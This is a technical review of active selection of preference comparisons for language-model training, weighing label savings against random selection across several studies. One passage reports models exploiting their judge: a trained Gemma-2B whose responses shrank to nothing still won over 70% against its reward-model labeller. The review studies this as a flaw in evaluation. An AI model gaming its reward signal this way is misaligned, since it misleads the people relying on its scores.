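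The smallest difference in quality that labellers can reliably detect depends on who they are, and a developer can measure it. One way is to take good responses, plant errors of different sizes in copies of them, and record how often labellers prefer the original. If they almost always catch a wrong dosage but choose at random when a date is off by a year, the developer knows to collect close comparisons of the first kind rather than the second.

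## Label savings measured against random selection

Random selection takes almost no computation and covers a candidate pool evenly, so any other way of choosing comparisons has to beat it. The usual measure is the label saving, the reduction in the number of labels needed to reach a given result. If random selection needs 10,000 labels to reach a given win rate and active selection needs 6,000, active selection saves 40%.

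### Conditions for a fair comparison

The selection method and random selection should have the same number of labels, including any used for a warm-up batch, tuning or deciding when to stop training. ADPO+, for example, used all the labels before it chose any pairs, so its results don't show a label saving. Both methods should also choose from the same candidates, generated by the same policy at the same stage of training, so that a gain from fresher responses isn't mistaken for a gain from selection.

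Results vary between training runs, so each method needs several random seeds. In *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024) ran each configuration nine times. On a task of summarising Reddit posts, the win rates of separate runs had a standard deviation of about 0.03. With that much variation, a difference in win rate between two methods has to reach about 0.07 to be significant at the 5% level with three runs per method, or about 0.03 with nine.

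The evaluator should be independent of the labeller. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case in which Gemma-2B was trained on labels from Beaver-7B, a reward model built for safety. The average response shrank from 206 characters to 4 after 300 training steps, and from step 500 all 16 sampled responses were empty. Beaver-7B still gave the trained model a win rate above 70% against the original.

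Computing costs count too, because an active method may have to generate and score many candidates for every label. How much these costs matter depends on the price of a label.

### A tenfold saving in simulation

The largest reported saving comes from Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They started from a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model that had supervised fine-tuning but no preference training, and used 200,000 training prompts with one label each. They simulated the labeller with a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback. They used the same reward model to measure the results, by comparing the trained model's answers with the starting model's on 1,000 other prompts.

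One study compared offline, periodic, online and information-directed training. The online and information-directed methods both update the models after every 64 labels. The online method chooses two of sixteen responses at random for labeling, while the information-directed method chooses the two on which the 100 members of an ensemble disagree most.

With fewer than 20,000 labels, the information-directed method matched the win rate that the offline method reached with 200,000.

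This tenfold saving combines the effects of continual updating and pair selection. All three alternatives did much better than offline training, so much of the gain didn't depend on choosing informative pairs. Asghari and colleagues plot a curve for every method, but they calculate a label saving only for the information-directed one.

Moving from offline to online also changes which responses the policy trains on, as well as when updates happen. The offline method trains the policy on random pairs of responses, while the online method also trains it on a second batch of 64 prompts with no new labels, using the responses with the highest and lowest estimated rewards among the sixteen. The reward model therefore spreads the information from each label to other responses.

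The online method also includes what Asghari and colleagues call an affirmative nudge. For a response Y compared with Y′, the policy update multiplies the gradient of Y's log-probability by

p(Y chosen over Y′) − 1/2 + ε,

where p is the reward model's prediction and ε is a small positive number. The method uses each pair in both orders. Without ε, the two multipliers add up to zero, so one response gains exactly as much weight as the other loses. With ε, they add up to 2ε, and the update favours the sampled responses overall. Without this nudge, performance collapsed after a certain number of batches. Stopping early or lowering the learning rate avoided the collapse but gave a worse final result.

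Only the comparison between the online and information-directed methods isolates pair selection, and the information-directed method did better. Their reward models also differ, since the online method uses a linear head and the information-directed method uses one with two hidden layers. The larger head probably doesn't explain the gain, because giving it to the other algorithms did not improve them. The ensemble can't have improved the reward estimate directly either, because its training leaves the backbone unchanged.

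The policy also trains on the pair that the labeller compared. Choosing pairs with high disagreement could therefore help by giving the policy more varied responses to learn from, even if the labels were no more informative than those for random pairs. An experiment that labels the pairs with the highest disagreement but trains the policy on other pairs could separate these effects.

The online methods generate 32 responses per label, and the offline method generates four. The online methods still generate fewer responses in total, because they reach the same win rate with 20,000 labels (640,000 responses), while the offline method needs 200,000 labels (800,000 responses). Asghari and colleagues don't report repeated runs, so it is unclear how much the curves would change with another seed.

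### The 1,000-fold projection

Asghari and colleagues also project that a million labels would give the information-directed method the same win rate as a billion offline labels. They fitted

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 (n/a)^(−b)

to the win rates of both methods, where n is the number of labels and the constants a and b differ between methods. If b₁ belongs to the information-directed method and b₂ to the offline one, the saving grows like n^(b₁/b₂ − 1).

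The tenfold saving at 20,000 labels was measured, but the 1,000-fold saving at a million is an extrapolation that requires b₁ to be about 2.2 times b₂. If b₁ were only 1.8 times b₂, the saving at a million labels would be about 230-fold, and at 1.5 times it would be about 70-fold. The extrapolation also assumes that the offline curve holds up to 5,000 times the largest number of labels in the experiment. The formula further assumes that both methods eventually win every comparison, although the simulator might rate two good answers equally.

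Even a measured label saving can be large when the improvement in win rate is small. If b₂ is 0.1 and offline training has reached a 75% win rate, ten times as many labels would raise the win rate to only 80%. A method that reached 80% with the original number of labels would therefore have a tenfold label saving.

### Where random selection held up

Oh and colleagues compared random and active selection in online DPO. They trained Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, starting each from a version fine-tuned on preferred responses. The prompts came from the harmlessness and helpfulness parts of Anthropic's HH data and from UltraFeedback, with 10,000 examples from each. The judges ranged from DeBERTa, an older and fairly weak reward model, to Skywork's 8B reward model and three versions of GPT-5. Both methods had the same label budget and 625 training steps, and each ran with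 three seeds.

Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of data, judge and model, and active selection in the other 10. The table shows some of the more informative cases. Capability is the change in average accuracy, in percentage points, on seven standard benchmarks.

| Data, judge and model | Win rate, random | Win rate, active | Capability, random | Capability, active |
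|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, Beaver, Gemma-2B | 0.55 | 0.76 | −9.6 | +0.1 |
| Harmlessness, DeBERTa, Gemma-2B | 0.79 | 0.97 | −12.4 | −0.4 |
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.85 | 0.66 | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| Helpfulness, Skywork, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.62 | 0.64 | +0.6 | −0.6 |
| UltraFeedback, GPT-5, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.55 | 0.49 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| UltraFeedback, DeBERTa, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.81 | 0.44 | +1.1 | −9.4 |

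Active selection beat random selection's win rate by more than 0.03 in only five combinations. In all five, the win rates for random selection had a standard deviation of about 0.2 or more across the three seeds, which suggests that some runs had failed. In some other combinations, active selection did clearly worse than random selection. With the three GPT-5 judges on UltraFeedback, training with active selection achieved almost nothing, with win rates between 0.49 and 0.52, while random selection reached 0.53 to 0.58.

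The same judge supplied the labels and measured the win rate, so a damaged model can still have a high win rate. With DeBERTa as the judge, one trained model answered a question about naphthalene with a remark about a rigged election. The benchmark scores are a useful check because no judge influenced them.

Oh and colleagues suggest that active selection may reduce such collapses, because it preserved Gemma-2B's capability on the harmlessness data where random selection did not. The full results support this only weakly. Average capability fell by more than nine points in six combinations with random selection and in three with active selection, all on UltraFeedback. If collapses were equally likely under both methods, a split at least this uneven would occur about half the time.

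One cycle of choosing pairs, labelling them and updating the policy took 181 seconds with active selection, about 20 times as long as the 9 seconds with random selection. At an assumed price of $4 per GPU-hour, the extra time costs about 19 cents per cycle, or 0.3 cents per label if each cycle collects 64 labels. That is trivial compared with the cost of a human label, but may not be compared with the cost of a label from a small reward model. A stronger objection to active selection than its cost is that it gave no consistent improvement.

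### What the entropy-and-margin rule selects

Oh and colleagues tested only one active rule, which they took from Muldrew and colleagues. It works in three steps:

1. Estimate the entropy of the policy's responses to each prompt, by generating several responses and averaging −log π(y | x). Keep the prompts with the highest values.
2. Take pairs of responses to these prompts and compute the implicit reward gap of each pair.
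3. Label the pairs with the largest gaps, whichever response the model favours.

High entropy means the policy's answers to a prompt vary a lot. The entropy estimate also tends to be higher for prompts with long answers, because −log π(y | x) is a sum over words.

The large gaps are meant to reveal pairs on which the model is confidently wrong. The DPO gradient gives each label a weight equal to the probability that the current model assigned to the opposite choice. If the estimated gap is m and the model picks the wrong response with probability q, the average weight is

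q σ(m) + (1 − q) σ(−m).

At a gap of zero, the average weight is 0.5. At a gap of 3, it is 0.95q + 0.05(1 − q), where q is the fraction of these comparisons the model gets wrong, so it exceeds 0.5 only if the model is wrong more than half the time. If the model's confidence is justified, q is about 0.05 and the average weight is 0.09.

Confident mistakes produce large updates, but they are usually too rare to make pairs with a large implicit gap the better choice on average. If the rule helps, a more likely reason is that the two responses in such a pair also have very different gradients, so each label moves the policy further.

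The entropy-and-margin rule is therefore a poor test of selection by the information matrix. It favours large gaps and ignores earlier labels, while the determinant score favours small estimated gaps and directions that earlier labels have not covered. The experiments by Shen and colleagues, in which D-opt outperformed other selection rules, are a closer test of the theory, although they also used simulated labels.

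Muldrew and colleagues found a modest benefit from their rule. They trained two models of about 0.8 billion parameters each, GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews and a Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts. In every round, GPT-4 labelled 128 pairs from a pool of 4,000 or 2,048 prompts, and the team retrained the policy from its starting point on all the labels so far. GPT-4 also judged the results.

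| Task and number of labels | Random | Entropy only | Gap only | Entropy and gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 256 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Reviews, 512 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Reviews, 768 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Summaries, 256 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Summaries, 512 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

On film reviews, the combined rule did slightly better with 512 labels than random selection did with 768, a saving of about a third. Entropy alone made little difference, and Muldrew and colleagues recommend using only the gap. None of the rules helped in the first round, when every implicit reward is still zero, so the gaps contain no information.

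### Why the two 2026 studies disagree

The two headline results measure different things. Asghari and colleagues compare a full online method with offline training, while Oh and colleagues train both methods online and vary only the selection. Oh and colleagues' result is better compared with the gap between Asghari and colleagues' online and information-directed methods, which is smaller than the tenfold figure.

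| | Asghari and colleagues | Oh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the active method chooses | Two of sixteen responses to a given prompt | Prompts and pairs of responses |
| Selection rule | Most disagreement among 100 ensemble members | High entropy, then a large implicit gap |
| Updates | Reward model and policy, after every 64 labels | Policy only, with four updates per sample |
| Measure | Labels needed for the same win rate | Win rate and capability after training |

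Oh and colleagues offer two explanations for their result. One is that the current policy's responses are already so informative that random pairs work well, and the other is that modern models learned so much in pretraining that they need little steering. Neither is enough on its own, because the candidates in the Google DeepMind experiment also came from the current policy, and Gemma 9B is larger than any model Oh and colleagues trained. The difference between the selection rules seems a more likely cause. Ensemble disagreement at least estimates what the reward model doesn't know, whereas a large implicit gap usually means the model is already confident.

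The candidate pool can change how well a selection rule works. Melikidze and colleagues also favoured large predicted gaps, and they report that as little as a sixth of the labels gave results as good as those of fixed datasets. But their candidates came from 30 models of very different quality, so a large predicted gap often reflected a real difference. A single policy's responses are much more alike, and the implicit reward may rank them badly.

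The size of the pool also matters. Muldrew and colleagues labelled only 3 to 6% of the candidates in each round. Oh and colleagues ran 625 steps with batches of 64 and four updates per sample, which appears to come to about 10,000 labels, as many as there were prompts. If so, random selection could cover nearly every prompt, and the active rule could label some prompts more often only by neglecting others.

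The update method probably contributes to the difference too. Asghari and colleagues tried updating the policy without a reward model, as online DPO does, and could not make this approach competitive. With a reward model, one informative label can improve the training signal for many unlabelled responses, whereas in online DPO each label directly trains the policy only on its own pair.

Finally, comparing methods only at the end of training can hide a saving in labels. Two methods may reach the same final win rate even though one got there with half the labels. In the film-review experiment, the gap rule's advantage fell from 0.06 at 256 labels to 0.02 at 768. But this effect can't explain the cases in which active selection finished well behind.

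### What simulated labellers leave out

Asghari and colleagues chose a simulator much larger than the model they trained, so that its preferences would be too complex for the trained model to reproduce easily. This makes the test harder, but the simulated choices still follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. The simulation also leaves out fatigue, missed differences between long answers, and the extra time people may need for difficult pairs. If an active rule selects pairs that people find hard to compare, labels could take longer and contain more errors, which would reduce the saving.

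If the same simulator is used to label and to evaluate, and it has a quirk such as a bias toward a certain format, a more efficient algorithm will learn the quirk more efficiently and its win rate will rise. A single simulator also leaves out the differences between people, so it can't be used to test methods that choose the annotator as well as the pair, such as those that Liu and colleagues describe.

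Human labels are noisy. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo, Tigas and colleagues, 2024) cites agreement rates of only 60 to 75% between labellers on preference data. If all pairs were equally difficult and labellers chose independently, 60% agreement would mean that each labeller picks the better response about 72% of the time.

### Evidence from human labels

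Melo and colleagues tested active selection on human comparisons of Reddit summaries. The pool contained about 93,000 comparisons but only about 14,000 different prompts. They froze a seven-billion-parameter language model, trained an ensemble of small networks on its features, and measured how well the ensemble predicted people's choices.

They first tried an established rule that picks the pairs expected to give the most information about the parameters. On the Reddit data, it did no better than random selection, which matches a 2022 result by Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving. The rule scored pairs one at a time but selected them in batches, and only about 70% of the prompts in a batch were distinct. Updating the information matrix within a batch is meant to solve this redundancy problem.

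BAL-PM, a method from Melo and colleagues, gives a bonus to prompts that lie in sparse regions of the feature space and have few labelled neighbours. It updates the bonus after each choice, so prompts similar to those already chosen are less likely to be picked for the same batch. BAL-PM needed 33% fewer labels than random selection on the Reddit data, and 68% fewer when the same models were tested on summaries of news articles. With fixed models of 70 and 140 billion parameters, the saving on the Reddit data was still 31 to 33%.

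Some of this gain probably comes from avoiding repeated prompts. Random selection drew several comparisons of the same prompt during training, and limiting it to one comparison per prompt would achieve part of the same gain. Melo and colleagues found that the uncertainty score and the diversity bonus both contributed, so diversity doesn't explain the whole gain.

Zhao and Jun's experiment on Anthropic's HH data also used human labels, and their greedy method beat random selection. The experiment meets most of the conditions for a fair test, because the methods chose from the same pool with the same budget and the judges had not supplied any labels.

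In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) obtained a less encouraging result on simulated robots and other control tasks. They compared five ways of estimating the uncertainty of a neural reward model, each with both random and active selection, over 12 tasks and 12 seeds. Active selection was significantly better for three of the five with simulated labels and a rule based on expected information, but it did not beat random selection for any of them with crowd-sourced human labels.

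They suggest that the human labels reflected the conflicting preferences of many people, which a model of a single annotator can't represent. None of the five methods predicted these labels well, so the results may be due more to the reward models than to the selection rule. But the rule mattered even with simulated labels. When Zhou and Biyik selected pairs by the disagreement between sampled models or by the entropy of the predicted choice, the two best methods did no better than with random pairs.

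How they estimated uncertainty sometimes mattered more than which pairs they chose. Their method, which tracks uncertainty in a small subspace of the network's weights, learned faster with random pairs than an ordinary ensemble did with active selection. Active selection also added little time, because the candidates already existed. A full run of their method took 12.1 minutes with active selection and 9.9 minutes with random selection, whereas Oh and colleagues measured a twentyfold difference.

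All three studies chose from comparisons that people had already labelled, and none used the human labels to train a language model. They show that active selection can make a reward model more accurate, but they can't test a loop in which people judge new responses from a changing policy. Such a test would be slow on the schedule that Asghari and colleagues used, because collecting 20,000 labels in batches of 64 takes 313 rounds. Labelling would take 13 days without a break if each batch took an hour, and more than ten months if each took a day. Larger batches would shorten this, but selection would then rely on older estimates and be more likely to pick redundant comparisons.
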